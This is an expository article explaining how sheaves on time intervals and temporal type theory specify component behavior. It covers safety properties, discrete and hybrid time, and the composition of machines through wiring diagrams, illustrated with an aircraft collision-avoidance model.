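# Sheaves and temporal type theory for specifying the behavior of interconnected systems

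## Why describe a system by its behavior over intervals of time

A sheaf is a mathematical structure that records how data on small regions fit together into data on larger ones. Geometers have used sheaves since the 1940s, mostly with regions of space. *Dynamical Systems and Sheaves* (Schultz, Spivak and Vasilakopoulou, 2019; first version 2016) uses them with intervals of time. It describes a system by the set of things the system can do over each interval, and organizes these sets as sheaves. *Temporal Type Theory* (Schultz and Spivak, 2017) adds a logic for stating and proving what such systems do. Both works are meant to help people who assemble systems from interacting parts specify exactly what each part does and derive from that what the whole will do.

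### Parts that call for different models

The work's motivating example is the United States National Airspace System, which consists of aircraft, pilots, radars, control towers and the links between them. One of its tasks is safe separation, or keeping aircraft at a safe distance from one another. Planes generally cannot communicate directly (Spivak and Schultz, 2018, *A higher-order temporal logic for dynamical systems*), so separation depends on radar, radio, ground control, the pilots and the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns a pilot of urgent situations and suggests a maneuver.

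An engineer would model these parts in quite different ways. Spivak (2017), in *Sheaf-theoretic analysis of networked dynamical systems*, describes the position of a plane with a differential equation, ẋ(t) = f(x(t), a(t)), where a(t) stands for the changing settings of the control yoke and throttle. For TCAS, which turns radar data into signals such as "climb!", he suggests a labeled transition system, a collection of states with labeled arrows for the jumps between them. Neither description fits the pilot well, because a pilot usually follows the advice but only after some delay. The parts also form a loop, since the advice depends on the planes' positions, which depend on how the pilots responded to earlier advice.

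Schultz and colleagues point out that the complexity of a composite system generally grows exponentially with the number of subsystems, so a single model of the whole system soon becomes intractable. Often nobody has the information to build one either. According to *Case Study*, from the Topos Institute, which Spivak co-founded, the makers of the radars and the makers of the collision avoidance systems did not consult each other. The alternative is to analyze the system compositionally, by studying each part separately and then combining the results by a fixed rule. If a supplier later redesigns one part, the analyses of the others remain valid.

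To combine descriptions of a system's parts, we need them to have something in common. A plane, a transition system and a hesitant pilot are built very differently, but each behaves in some way over any interval of time, and we can compare and combine these behaviors. The descriptions cover intervals rather than instants because some behaviors can't be seen at a single instant. Detecting a three-second delay, for example, requires a recording longer than three seconds.

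### Components, interfaces and contracts

A component is a part of a system that exchanges signals with its surroundings through ports. Each port carries signals of a specified type, and the ports together form the component's interface. The component's internal behavior is hidden, so only the signals at its ports are visible from outside. Spivak gives the example of delayed addition, a component with ports A, B and C that satisfies A(t + 1) = B(t) + C(t) at every time t. This component has to store the sums from the past second, and what it holds at a given moment is its internal state. Many internal behaviors may produce the same combination of visible signals. If no internal behavior produces a given combination, the component cannot exhibit it.

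A supplier who wants to keep a component's inner workings secret can still guarantee something about its behavior at its ports. This guarantee is a behavioral contract. Schultz and Spivak illustrate it with a thermostat, a furnace and a room. The thermostat's maker guarantees that it senses the temperature and signals the furnace when the room is too cold, and the furnace's maker guarantees that it heats the air at a certain rate after the signal. The room's contract is that it loses heat no faster than some maximum rate. From these three contracts, one may hope to prove that the temperature stays within certain bounds. Whether this can be proved depends on the numbers in the contracts, because if the room can lose heat faster than the furnace supplies it, the room can get too cold even when all three contracts are met.

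### Presheaves and sheaves

Film clips are an example of behavior over intervals. For each length ℓ, there is a set B(ℓ) of all possible clips, with picture and sound, that last ℓ seconds. Schultz and Spivak call this kind of assignment a behavior type, and each member of B(ℓ) a section of length ℓ. Cutting out the part of a 60-second clip between second 30 and second 50 gives a 20-second clip. This operation is called restriction. Cutting out the whole clip changes nothing, and cutting out a part of a part gives the same result as cutting out the smaller part directly. An assignment of sets to intervals, with restrictions that obey these two rules, is a presheaf.

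Gluing reverses restriction by joining sections on smaller pieces into a section on the whole. Suppose the last ten seconds of a 60-second clip are identical to the first ten seconds of a 20-second clip. An editor can overlap the identical parts to make a 70-second clip, and there is only one way to do this. A presheaf is a sheaf if, whenever sections on the pieces of a cover agree where the pieces overlap, exactly one section on the whole restricts to all of them. The combined section must therefore exist, and the pieces must determine it completely.

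The clips of a single film form a presheaf, because each clip can be restricted to a shorter interval, but matching clips may not glue. Suppose the film goes black twice, for two seconds each time. A clip that ends with the first black stretch matches a clip that begins with the second, but splicing them together skips everything in between and produces a clip that does not occur in the film.

The same thing happens with specifications. Schultz and Spivak consider functions f that vary by at most 5 over an interval, meaning that |f(t₁) − f(t₂)| ≤ 5 for all times t₁ and t₂ in it. If f is a room temperature that rises from 18 to 22 degrees in one hour and from 22 to 26 in the next, it meets this requirement over each hour but not over the two hours together. An engineer may well want such a requirement, so Schultz and Spivak later gave their logic a modified time-line on which types like this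 one also count as sheaves.

The set of sections over an interval depends on the interval's length, not its date, so the same behaviors are possible over a minute today as over a minute tomorrow. If the date matters, the modeler has to add a clock explicitly. Schultz and colleagues also assume that time passes at the same rate for every component. They suggest other formalisms, such as event structures, for parallel processes that do not interact, or for relativistic effects.

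These definitions use category theory. A category consists of objects and arrows between them, called morphisms, with a rule for composing arrows that meet end to end and an identity arrow on each object. Sets and functions form a category. So do lengths of time, with an arrow for each way of placing a shorter interval inside a longer one. Schultz and colleagues build their sheaves on this category, called Int. The sheaves are themselves the objects of another category, whose morphisms convert sections of one behavior type into sections of another compatibly with restriction. Taking the soundtrack of a film clip is an example of such a morphism. A category of sheaves of this kind is a topos, which resembles the category of sets closely enough that one can form pairs, collections of maps and subtypes in it, and can reason almost as if about ordinary elements. The main difference is that a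 statement can have truth values other than true and false. A temperature may be above 20 degrees for only part of an interval, for example, so the truth value has to record when the statement holds. The logic of the topos works with these richer truth values, and the rule "P or not P" does not generally hold in it.

### Safety and liveness

Requirements on a system differ in how an observer could detect a violation. Schultz and Spivak call a requirement a safety property if a behavior that complies over an interval also complies over every shorter interval inside it. Spivak's slogan is "Compliance on an interval means compliance throughout." In presheaf terms, the compliant sections are closed under restriction. Schultz and Spivak read such a property as a refutable claim, which a behavior satisfies over an interval unless some part of that interval shows a violation.

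Their example is the requirement that whenever event a happens, event b happens 10 seconds later. No recording shorter than 10 seconds can show a violation, so every such recording counts as compliant. In one run, a happens at second 2 but b does not happen at second 12. One observer records from second 0 to second 8 and another from second 5 to second 13. Both recordings comply, and they agree where they overlap, but gluing them together gives a 13-second recording that shows the violation. A safety property that holds on a recording must therefore hold on every restriction of it, but it need not hold when compliant recordings are glued together. A specification language that required it to hold there too would accept this faulty system.

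In computer science, a liveness property requires that something eventually happen. Suppose the maker of a warning device guarantees only that an alert will come at some point. A pilot who has waited a year without an alert has not refuted the guarantee, because the alert could still come. If a finite behavior complies unless it refutes the guarantee, then every finite behavior complies, and the guarantee excludes nothing. If the guarantee instead means "an alert occurs during this interval," then an hour with one alert complies but most of the minutes inside it do not, so compliance is not preserved when a behavior is restricted to a shorter interval.

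Goguen, in *Sheaf Semantics for Concurrent Interacting Objects*, found a related difficulty with fairness, the requirement that a system not neglect any waiting process forever. Fairness gives a presheaf that satisfies the gluing condition for finitely many pieces but not for infinitely many, so it is not a sheaf. If a process waits from the start, any finite run in which it is still waiting could continue fairly, so the presheaf must include all of these runs. They glue together into an infinite run in which the process waits forever, which is unfair.

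Schultz and Spivak accept the limitation that their logic can express only safety properties. The practical remedy is to set a deadline. "An alert within five seconds" is refutable, and it is also closer to what people want from a collision warning, since an alert after the collision would satisfy the open-ended promise.

### Origins

The idea of identifying a system with what it can do comes from control theory, where Jan Willems developed it from the 1980s onward. In *The Behavioral Approach to Modeling and Control of Dynamical Systems*, Willems calls a model an "exclusion law." Ohm's law, V = RI, allows some pairs of voltage and current and excludes the rest, without making either quantity the cause of the other. Willems describes a system that changes over time by a set of times, a set of signal values, and the system's behavior, which is the set of trajectories that the model permits.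 The Dutch Institute of Systems and Control still teaches this approach to graduate students, and its course outline *Behavioral Systems Theory* (2026) defines behavior in the same way.

Schultz and Spivak define trajectories over intervals of every length, rather than over the whole of time as Willems does, because they reason that nobody can observe an infinitely long behavior. The equation f′ = 1 + f², for example, has the solution tan(t) between −π/2 and π/2, and it becomes infinite at both ends. No solution covers the whole time-line, so a definition that admits only complete trajectories would leave the equation with no behavior. Schultz and Spivak also give the example of a population of wolves and deer that reaches a state from which, according to the model, one of the species must die out. The history up to that point contains no extinction, and an analyst would want to describe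 it even though it has no acceptable continuation.

Willems regards the division of signals into inputs and outputs as an unphysical starting point, but Schultz and colleagues keep it because they want to know when a network of components responds deterministically to its inputs.

The category-theoretic treatment of time goes back to F. William Lawvere's *State Categories and Response Functors*, a draft on the foundations of continuum physics that he circulated in May 1986 and the Lawvere Archive published after his death (Lawvere, 2024). Lawvere treats states as objects of a category and processes as morphisms between them. To each process x he assigns an interval, which consists of all the ways to split x into an earlier and a later part. He also gives each process a duration d(x), and requires that whenever d(x) = t₀ + t₁, exactly one pair of processes with durations t₀ and t₁ composes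 to x. For example, a five-second process splits after two seconds in exactly one way. Schultz and Spivak note that sheaves on Int are equivalent to categories with durations of this kind. Lawvere also stated his own sheaf condition, "causal completeness", which requires that if all the later effects of a state are coherently present, then the state itself is present and unique. The categories of states that satisfy this condition form a topos.

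Goguen brought sheaves to computing in work he presented as a lecture in March 1990. He begins with the example of an armchair that someone glimpses in profile through a doorway, later sees from the front, and never sees from behind. The observer has only a collection of partial observations, and Goguen proposes to treat software objects, circuits and other concurrent systems in the same way. His intervals of time typically start when the system comes into being, whereas an interval in Int has no fixed starting time.

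A project with NASA and the aerospace company Honeywell prompted the 2016 and 2017 texts. According to Topos Institute, Honeywell researchers approached Spivak because of NextGen, a program that aimed to double the number of planes in the sky while allowing one error per billion hours of flight. The institute also quotes NASA's assessment that the research "really changes the way one thinks about systems of systems." NASA was praising an approach, and the institute quoting it is an interested party. Schultz and Spivak's proof concerns a single airplane that must keep clear of the ground, and Spivak calls the model a vast simplification of the airspace system. NASA has continued to explore category theory in other ways. *Formal Structures in Systems Ontology towards Air Traffic Management Architectures* reports on a collaboration with the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory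 that combines category theory with ontology, the philosophical study of what kinds of things there are.

*Analyzing the topological structure of composite dynamical systems* (Robinson, Szulczewski and Thorson, 2025) places sheaves over the network of parts instead of over time. It attaches time series to a diagram of how data pass between subsystems, and applies the method to part of the Bering Sea food web.

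## Describing a component as a sheaf on time intervals

To specify a component in this framework, an engineer gives a set of sections for every length of time and a rule for restricting them. The category Int determines which restrictions exist, and its covers determine which sections must glue.

### Lengths, translations and cuts

The objects of Int are the nonnegative real numbers. Each object ℓ represents a length of time, pictured as the interval [0, ℓ]. A morphism from ℓ′ to ℓ is a translation Trₚ, which slides the interval [0, ℓ′] forward by p to [p, p + ℓ′]. The result must lie inside [0, ℓ], so 0 ≤ p ≤ ℓ − ℓ′. For example, a 20-second interval fits into a 60-second interval at any p from 0 to 40, so Int has one morphism from 20 to 60 for each of these placements, and none from 60 to 20. Translating by p′ and then by p is the same as translating by p + p′, and Tr₀ is the identity.

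In a presheaf X on Int, each translation from ℓ′ to ℓ gives a restriction map from X(ℓ) to X(ℓ′). For a section x of length ℓ, Schultz and colleagues write x|[p, p + ℓ′] for the part of x between p and p + ℓ′. A section of length zero is a germ. The section x has a germ x|[p, p] at each instant p, including a left endpoint germ x|[0, 0] and a right endpoint germ x|[ℓ, ℓ].

A cover of [0, ℓ] consists of two intervals [0, p] and [p, ℓ], for any p between 0 and ℓ, which share only the instant p. Two sections x₁ and x₂, of lengths ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, are compatible if the right endpoint germ of x₁ equals the left endpoint germ of x₂. X is a sheaf if every compatible pair has exactly one gluing, a section x₁ ∗ x₂ of length ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ that begins with x₁ and ends with x₂.

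This rule also covers the film clips described earlier, which overlapped for ten seconds. An editor can trim the second clip to start where the first one ends, and glue the two at that instant. Because gluings are unique, the result still contains the whole second clip.

Under this rule, any section that ends in a germ g can continue with any section that begins in g, so the modeler must include in the germ everything about the past that limits what may happen next. If a device behaves differently after it has issued a warning, its germs must record the warning. A germ can hold a lot of information even though it has no duration. In the delayed-addition component, for example, each germ contains a function, defined on a one-second interval, that records the sums from the past second.

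We can picture germs as places and sections as arrows between them. A section of length ℓ is an arrow of length ℓ from its left germ to its right germ, and gluing two sections means following one arrow and then the next. Lawvere's categories with durations are based on this picture.

### Signals and smooth curves

The most permissive behavior type for a port allows every signal with values in some set S. Schultz and colleagues call it Fnc(S), and its sections of length ℓ are all the functions from [0, ℓ] to S. A germ is an element of S, so two signals glue if the last value of one is the first value of the other. A temperature in this sheaf can jump between 18 and 40 degrees at every instant.

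Fnc(S) is still useful for describing what a component displays. A morphism from a sheaf A to Fnc(S) is equivalent to a function from the germs of A to S. Applying this function to the germ of a section at each instant gives a signal. To specify a gauge whose reading depends only on the present state, an engineer only has to assign a reading to each state.

The constant sheaf on a set S is at the other extreme, with S as its set of sections at every length. It suits a quantity that never changes during operation, such as an aircraft's wingspan.

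An altitude needs something in between, because a plane cannot jump from one height to another or reverse its vertical speed in an instant. Taking all n times continuously differentiable curves as sections and ordinary points as germs does not give a sheaf. Suppose that in one section a plane climbs at 10 meters per second until it reaches 3,600 meters, and that in another it starts at 3,600 meters and descends at 10 meters per second. Both curves are smooth, and they would be compatible because they agree at the point where they meet. The sheaf condition would then require a smooth curve joining them, but the only function that joins them has a corner at the top, where it has no derivative.

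Schultz and colleagues solve this by taking jets as the sections of length zero. The n-jet of a curve at an instant is its value and first n derivatives there. The climb ends with the 1-jet (3,600, +10) and the descent starts with (3,600, −10). These jets differ, so the sections are not compatible and need not glue. If the n-jets agree, the joined curve is again n times continuously differentiable. For curves with derivatives of every order, the jet contains all of them.

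The modeler must choose n. With n = 0, the germs are points and curves may have corners. With n = 1, the velocity must be continuous, but the acceleration may jump. Ignoring a curve's higher derivatives converts it to a less smooth type, so a port that accepts curves with n = 1 can also receive curves with n = 2.

### Solutions of a differential equation

A plane that obeys the equation ẋ = f(x, a), where a represents the pilot's control settings, also gives an interval sheaf. Schultz and colleagues define its sections of length ℓ as all pairs (a, x) of smooth functions on [0, ℓ] that satisfy the equation throughout. Restricting a solution to a shorter interval gives another solution. Two solutions whose jets match where they meet also join to form a solution, because the equation only constrains what happens at each instant.

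The equation also reduces the information in a germ. Given x and the jet of a at some instant, the equation gives ẋ, and differentiating it repeatedly gives all the higher derivatives of x. A germ therefore amounts to the plane's state together with the jet of the controls, or just the state if the equation has no controls.

A solution may exist for only a limited time. The earlier example f′ = 1 + f² has the general solution f(t) = tan(t + c), which is finite on [0, ℓ] only if c is greater than −π/2 and c + ℓ is less than π/2. Both can hold only if ℓ is less than π, so the sheaf has no sections of length π or more. With time in seconds, a solution that starts at 0 lasts for less than π/2, or about 1.57 seconds, and one that starts at 1 lasts for less than 0.79 seconds. A solution that lasts for three seconds must start below about −7.

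The sheaf condition requires compatible sections to glue, but it allows sections that cannot be extended to a longer interval. An engineer who expects a component to run for an hour should therefore check that the model has sections of that length.

Whether a section can have length exactly π depends on whether the intervals include their endpoints. In their later book, Schultz and Spivak use open intervals and require that compatible sections on all strictly smaller intervals determine one section on the whole interval, so tan t is a section over the open interval from −π/2 to π/2. The intervals in Int are closed, so a section of length π would need finite values at both endpoints, where tan t has none.

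### Discrete time: graphs and paths

A controller that acts once per clock tick needs only sections of whole-number length, so its designer can use the category of discrete intervals, whose objects are the natural numbers and whose morphisms are translations by whole numbers. The covers cut an interval at a whole number. Schultz and colleagues do not consider any one notion of time the best, because the more a language can express about systems, the harder it becomes to answer questions about them.

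Using discrete intervals makes the description much simpler, because a sheaf on them is the same thing as a directed graph, a collection of vertices joined by one-way edges. The vertices of a sheaf X's graph are the germs X(0), and the edges are the sections X(1), each running from its left endpoint germ to its right endpoint germ. Conversely, a graph defines a sheaf whose sections of length n are all the paths of n edges. Restriction selects part of a path, and two paths glue if one ends at the vertex where the other begins.

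Schultz and colleagues prove that these constructions undo each other by checking both directions. A graph's paths of length 0 and 1 are its vertices and edges, so converting the graph to a sheaf and back gives the same graph. In a sheaf, cutting a section of length n at 1, 2, and so on up to n − 1 gives n sections of length 1 with matching endpoints. These form a path, and since gluing is unique, the path determines the original section. A finite graph therefore completely specifies the behavior over every whole-number length.

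For example, a simplified collision avoidance device can advise level flight, climbing or descending. If its designer knows only that it issues one of the three at each tick, the graph has three vertices and an edge from each vertex to every vertex, including itself. A section of length n is then any list of n + 1 pieces of advice, so there are 27 sections of length 2. Speranzon, Spivak and Varadarajan (2018), in *Abstraction, Composition and Contracts*, give the device a transition rule that never leads straight from climbing to descending, so no path in the device's own graph contains that step.

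### A discrete signal of length 1.5

The plane follows a differential equation and the device follows a graph, so a model of both needs a common notion of time. Going from continuous to discrete time is easy if we keep only the sections whose length is a whole number. The reverse is harder because a discrete signal has no obvious section of length 1.5.

The number of edges that an interval touches depends on its length and on where between two ticks it starts. In a path of two edges, the part between times 0.25 and 1.75 has length 1.5, with half of it on each edge. If we used the sections of length 1 for this part, we would have to keep one edge and drop the other, with no good reason for the choice. Keeping two edges does not work in general either, because in a longer path the part between 0.75 and 2.25 also has length 1.5 but touches three edges.

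Schultz and colleagues therefore record the starting point, which they call the phase r. It is the time since the last tick, with 0 ≤ r < 1. A section of length ℓ is now a phase r together with a discrete section of length ⌈r + ℓ⌉ (r + ℓ rounded up to a whole number). This is the shortest run of whole ticks that contains the interval from r to r + ℓ.

In the paper's example, the phase is 2/3 and the length is 29/6. The interval ends at 2/3 + 29/6 = 5.5, so the section has to include a discrete section of length 6. Suppose we restrict it to the part from 2.5 to 4.5 on the same scale. The new phase is 0.5, the fractional part of 2.5. The smallest run of whole ticks that contains this part goes from 2 to 5, so we keep those three of the original six edges.

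The same formula gives the germs. A germ is a vertex at phase 0 and an edge at any other phase, where the edge is the step the signal is in the middle of. Two parts of a signal that meet partway through a step can be joined only if the step is the same in both.

The graph with one vertex and one loop represents a discrete signal that only ticks. Applying the conversion to it gives the sheaf Sync, which has exactly one section for each phase at every length. Restricting a section with phase θ to a part that starts at p gives a section whose phase is the fractional part of θ + p. Schultz and colleagues picture a section of length ℓ as a helix of height ℓ, and turning the helix changes its phase.

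Sync is needed because two discrete signals, converted separately, each acquire their own phase. One could then tick on the second and the other half a second later, even though the designer meant both to follow the same clock. Synchronous sheaves prevent this. They are interval sheaves equipped with a morphism to Sync, which gives every section a phase, and one combines only sections whose phases are equal. The plane's motion does not depend on when the clock ticks, so to make it synchronous one pairs each of its sections with every possible phase. Schultz and colleagues prove that one can recover a discrete sheaf from its synchronous version.

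The scheme assumes a single tick length. A radar that sweeps every four seconds and a controller that acts every second can share a one-second tick, but two devices whose periods have no common divisor cannot share a tick.

### Jumps in continuous time

In a converted discrete signal, time passes along the edges of the graph, and each vertex takes only an instant. Many devices instead stay in one state for a while and then switch abruptly, as when a warning display shows "climb" for some seconds and then changes to something else. Schultz and Spivak use walks to describe these devices. A walk of length ℓ through a graph is a finite path with a positive duration for each vertex, where the durations add up to ℓ and the edges take no time.

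The two conversions give quite different results for the graph with one vertex and one loop. The first produces Sync, a regular ticking in which only the phase can vary. The second produces walks through the graph, which are pulses at any finite set of instants. Schultz and Spivak suggest that these could model music or the firing of neurons.

In a walk nothing changes between jumps. A hybrid sheaf describes a system that both moves and jumps, by adding jumps to an interval sheaf V of continuous behaviors. To build one, Speranzon and colleagues list the permitted jumps as edges, each from one germ of V to another, and add a loop at every germ to mean that no jump occurs there. A section of positive length is a section of V with an edge arriving at its left germ and an edge leaving its right germ. A section of length zero is a single edge. If restriction cuts off one end of a section, a loop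 replaces the edge at that end.

So far every jump is at the end of a section, and the sections form only a presheaf. The last stage, sheafification, adds the missing gluings. Two sections join if one ends with the same edge that the other starts with. After this stage a section is a finite chain of continuous pieces with jumps between them. At the instant of a jump the germ is the edge, which records the situation before and after the jump, so the modeler does not have to decide which of the two values the signal has then.

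Schultz and Spivak give a version of the construction inside their logic and show that it depends only on the set of jumps, the germs that each jump connects, and V. V can be any behavior type and does not have to come from a differential equation.

Speranzon and colleagues apply the method to their collision avoidance device, which updates its advice at a fixed period τ. For the device's input, V is a timer that runs from 0 to τ. Each possible input has an edge that takes the timer from τ back to 0. V has no section longer than τ, so the timer must jump to continue, and every jump carries an input. For the output, each state of V is a piece of advice and a timer reading. The advice stays the same until the timer reaches τ, and a jump may then change it. The device's internal states have the same form, except that the current state and the input determine where each jump leads.

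As the timer shows, an edge permits a jump but does not force one. Suppose a furnace has to switch on when the room cools to 18 degrees. An edge from "off at 18 degrees" to "on at 18 degrees" is not enough, because the room could cool below 18 degrees with the furnace still off. The modeler also has to remove from V every section in which the furnace is off below 18 degrees.

Schultz and Spivak also construct walks without a fixed period, in which the time between jumps may be anything from a to b. The state again includes a timer, and a jump can occur at any reading in that range and resets the timer to 0. A section can contain only finitely many jumps, however. In an idealized model of a bouncing ball, the bounces become shorter and shorter, and infinitely many take place in a finite time. A section can cover any finite number of these bounces, but it cannot extend to the moment when the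 ball comes to rest.

The device's output still does not fit the plane's equation, because the plane's sections contain smooth control signals, while abrupt changes in advice make the elevator angle change in steps. Speranzon and colleagues therefore extend the plane's model to accept piecewise constant controls. They call the whole conversion very laborious but mechanical enough to automate. Their example is much simpler than a real system, since it ignores the different climb and descent rates that the real TCAS can advise and treats the pilot's delay as negligible.

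### One clock for every component

Every morphism in Int moves an interval without stretching it, and a morphism of sheaves turns a section of length ℓ into another section of length ℓ. These two facts build in the assumption that time passes at the same rate for every component.

A component in the model can be a clock that drifts, as real clocks do. Its sections could be all the functions whose clock reading advances by between 0.9999 and 1.0001 seconds for each second of actual time. The framework still requires an actual time to measure the drift against.

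Synchronous sheaves require a stronger assumption, that components share the same ticks as well as the same rate. Speranzon and colleagues give an example in which both aircraft's clocks follow GPS time and each aircraft instantly receives the other's altitude and maneuver. Their model therefore has no section in which an aircraft loses its GPS signal or a message arrives late. To study those failures, an engineer would have to give each aircraft its own timer and add a delay to the radio link.

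Schultz and colleagues suggest event structures for parallel processes that do not interact. An event structure consists of a set of events, an order that records which events must come before others, and a record of which events exclude each other. If two processes never communicate, an event structure need not order the events of one relative to those of the other. Interval sheaves place the events of both processes on a shared time-line, even when their order doesn't matter. But event structures in their basic form do not include durations, so they cannot express a requirement such as "an alert within five seconds." Collision avoidance depends on such requirements, which is a good reason to accept a shared time-line there.

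## Wiring components together

A shared timeline lets us compare two components' signals moment by moment. To connect the components, we also have to record which signals each one receives and which it sends. Schultz and colleagues do this by adding two morphisms to the sheaf that describes a component.

### Machines

A machine consists of a sheaf S of internal behaviors, a sheaf A of input signals, a sheaf B of output signals, and two morphisms, in: S → A and out: S → B. Morphisms preserve length, so an internal behavior that lasts five seconds has a five-second input and a five-second output. If the machine has several input ports, a section of A consists of one signal for each, and a section of B likewise consists of one signal for each output port.

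Schultz and colleagues give two simple examples of machines. Any morphism from A to B becomes a machine if we take A itself as the sheaf S of internal behaviors. This machine converts its input instantly and stores nothing. If S instead consists of all pairs of an input signal and an output signal, every input can occur with every output, so the machine imposes no constraint.

The definition treats A and B alike, so exchanging a machine's two morphisms gives another machine, even if nobody could build it. "Input" and "output" are therefore only labels until one asks whether a machine can respond to any input it receives.

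### Moore machines and differential equations

Engineers often describe a digital controller by a set Q of states and two functions. The update function u takes the current input and state to the next state, and the readout function r takes the current state to an output. If all the sets are finite and the designer has chosen a starting state, this is a Moore machine.

A warning device, for example, receives the input "clear" or "threat" at each tick. Its state is the advice "level" or "climb," which the readout displays. The update function sets the state to "climb" after a threat and to "level" after a clear reading.

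Schultz and colleagues turn such a system into a machine in the sheaf sense by defining a section of length n as a pair of lists, inputs a₀, …, aₙ and states s₀, …, sₙ, in which sᵢ₊₁ = u(aᵢ, sᵢ) for every i below n. The morphism "in" keeps the list of inputs, and "out" applies r to each state. For example, one section of length 2 for the warning device has the inputs threat, clear, clear and the states level, climb, level. The last input has no effect within this section because it determines only the next state. A section may start in any state, since it may begin in the middle of a run.

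A differential equation with controls becomes a machine in much the same way. The equation ṡ = f(a, s) replaces the update function, and S is the sheaf of solutions (a, s) described earlier. The morphism "in" keeps a, and "out" applies the readout r to s at each instant. In the aircraft model of Speranzon and colleagues, the state has four components, but the readout returns only the altitude. The other three affect the motion but do not appear at any port.

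### Wiring diagrams

A wiring diagram connects the ports of inner boxes to one another and to the ports of an outer box that surrounds them. It assigns each inner input port a source, which is either an inner output port or an outer input port, and assigns each outer output port an inner output port as its source. The two ends of every wire must have the same behavior type.

Because these assignments are functions, each receiving port has exactly one source. One output may feed several inputs, or none, but two outputs cannot feed the same input. To add two signals, an engineer has to include a component that adds them.

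No wire may run directly from an outer input to an outer output. Such a wire would act as a component whose output always equals its current input, and Schultz and colleagues point out that no dynamical system of the kinds above does this. A Moore machine's readout depends only on its state, so an input cannot affect the output until the next tick.

The diagram does not show what happens inside the boxes. Any machine with the right ports can fill a box, so an engineer can replace one supplier's radar with another's without redrawing the diagram.

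### The composition rule

Given a wiring diagram and a machine for each inner box, the following steps produce a machine for the outer box.

1. Place the inner machines side by side and treat them as one machine S. A section of S of length ℓ is a choice of one section of length ℓ for each component.
2. Choose a signal y of length ℓ for the outer input ports.
3. Use the diagram to work out which signals arrive at the inner input ports. These depend on y and on the components' outputs, so we can write them as φ(y, out(s)), where φ copies each signal along its wire.
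4. Keep the pair (s, y) only if the signals that arrive are the ones that the components' behaviors take as input.

The sections of the composite machine T are therefore

T(ℓ) = {(s, y) : s ∈ S(ℓ), y ∈ Y(ℓ), in(s) = φ(y, out(s))},

where Y is the sheaf of outer input signals. The input of the composite behavior (s, y) is y, and its output consists of those signals in out(s) that the diagram connects to outer output ports. Category theorists call a set of matching pairs like this a pullback.

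T is again a sheaf. If two sections of T meet at matching germs, their component behaviors glue, and so do their outer inputs. The required equation holds on each piece, so it also holds on the whole interval, because signals glue in only one way.

Schultz and colleagues take parallel placement and feedback as the basic operations and derive series composition from them. Two components placed side by side form a single machine, so connecting the first to the second in series is a case of feedback, with a wire running from an output of that machine back to one of its own inputs.

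### Two machines in series

Suppose the warning device sends its advice to a pilot who carries it out one tick later. The pilot is also a Moore machine, with the states "level" and "climb." Its update function sets the next state to the current advice, and its readout returns the current state as the maneuver. The outer input feeds the device, the device's output feeds the pilot, and the pilot's output feeds the outer output.

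Each machine on its own has 16 sections of length 2, because there are eight possible lists of three inputs and two possible starting states. That makes 256 pairs of sections. A pair belongs to the composite only if the pilot receives the same three pieces of advice that the device sends. Each section of the device therefore determines the pilot's inputs but not the pilot's starting state, so 32 pairs remain.

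Eight of these 32 joint paths start with both machines at "level." Each row of the table represents two of these eight paths, because the input at tick 2 can be either value without affecting anything shown.

| Inputs at ticks 0 and 1 | Device at ticks 0, 1, 2 | Pilot at ticks 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| clear, clear | level, level, level | level, level, level |
| clear, threat | level, level, climb | level, level, level |
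| threat, clear | level, climb, level | level, level, climb |
| threat, threat | level, climb, climb | level, level, climb |

A threat at tick 0 leads to a climb at tick 2, never at tick 1. Neither component has a two-tick delay, so this delay is a property of the composite. The first two rows have the same output, although the device's state differs at tick 2. Someone who sees only the pilot's maneuvers cannot tell the two rows apart until the next tick.

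### A delay fed back into itself

A delay box takes a signal of behavior type B and outputs it a fixed time later. To build one with a 2-second delay, Schultz and colleagues let an internal behavior of length ℓ be a section x of B of length ℓ + 2. The output is the first ℓ seconds of x, and the input is the last ℓ seconds.

For example, an internal behavior over 5 seconds is a 7-second signal x. The output is the part of x from second 0 to second 5, and the input is the part from second 2 to second 7. At the start, the box releases x(0) while it takes in x(2), which comes out two seconds later. The germs of this machine are 2-second sections of B, because the box always holds the past two seconds of input.

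Swapping the two morphisms gives a machine whose output runs two seconds ahead of its input. It satisfies the definition of a machine, but it works only if the input later matches what the machine has already output.

Two 1-second delays in series make a 2-second delay. An internal behavior of each box is a signal of length ℓ + 1. Because the boxes share a wire, the first ℓ seconds of one signal must equal the last ℓ seconds of the other. By the sheaf condition, two signals that overlap in this way glue to exactly one signal of length ℓ + 2, which is an internal behavior of the 2-second box.

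Now connect the output of the 2-second delay to its own input, and also to an outer output port so that the signal remains visible. There is no outer input, so the composition rule leaves a single condition, that the last ℓ seconds of x equal the first ℓ seconds. For a signal with values at each instant, this means

x(t + 2) = x(t) for all t from 0 to ℓ.

The behaviors of the loop are therefore the signals that repeat every two seconds, including constant signals and signals that repeat every second. With discrete time, a 2-tick delay and the values 0 and 1, the loop has four behaviors of each length: 0000…, 1111…, 0101… and 1010….

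A loop cannot hold every 2-second signal, because the end of the signal has to match its beginning. The behavior type determines how closely they must match. For example, the signal sin(πt/2) starts and ends at 0. If B contains all continuous curves, this signal can circulate as a series of identical humps. If B requires a continuous first derivative, the signal cannot circulate, because its slope is π/2 at the start and −π/2 at the end, which would leave a corner where one hump meets the next.

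The loop continues indefinitely from any signal it can hold. Other feedback loops may have no way to continue, or more than one, and the composition rule does not detect either case.

### Grouping the parts

Large systems have several levels. Spivak draws the airspace as a network of two planes, a radar and a satellite, and the inside of one plane as a smaller network with a collision avoidance system, a pilot, and jets and wings. An analyst can compose each plane first and then connect the planes, or can first group the two collision avoidance systems to study how they coordinate and add the pilots and airframes later. Spivak says the outcome is the same however the components are grouped.

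In formal terms, machines form an algebra of wiring diagrams. An algebra assigns to each box the collection of machines that fit its ports, and to each wiring diagram an operation that turns machines for the inner boxes into a machine for the outer box. If one diagram sits inside a box of another, applying their operations in turn must give the same result as applying the combined diagram's operation. Schultz and colleagues prove that machines meet this requirement.

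Three components in series can be composed in two ways. Composing the first two and then adding the third gives behaviors of the form ((s₁, s₂), s₃), while starting with the last two gives (s₁, (s₂, s₃)). The same signals have to agree on the same two wires in both cases, and only the brackets differ. The two composites are therefore isomorphic, meaning that their behaviors correspond one to one, rather than equal.

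Grouping components does not make the final model smaller. A chain of 20 components with two states each has 2²⁰ combined states, or about a million, regardless of the order of composition. The model gets smaller when an analyst can replace each component with a summary and compose the summaries instead.

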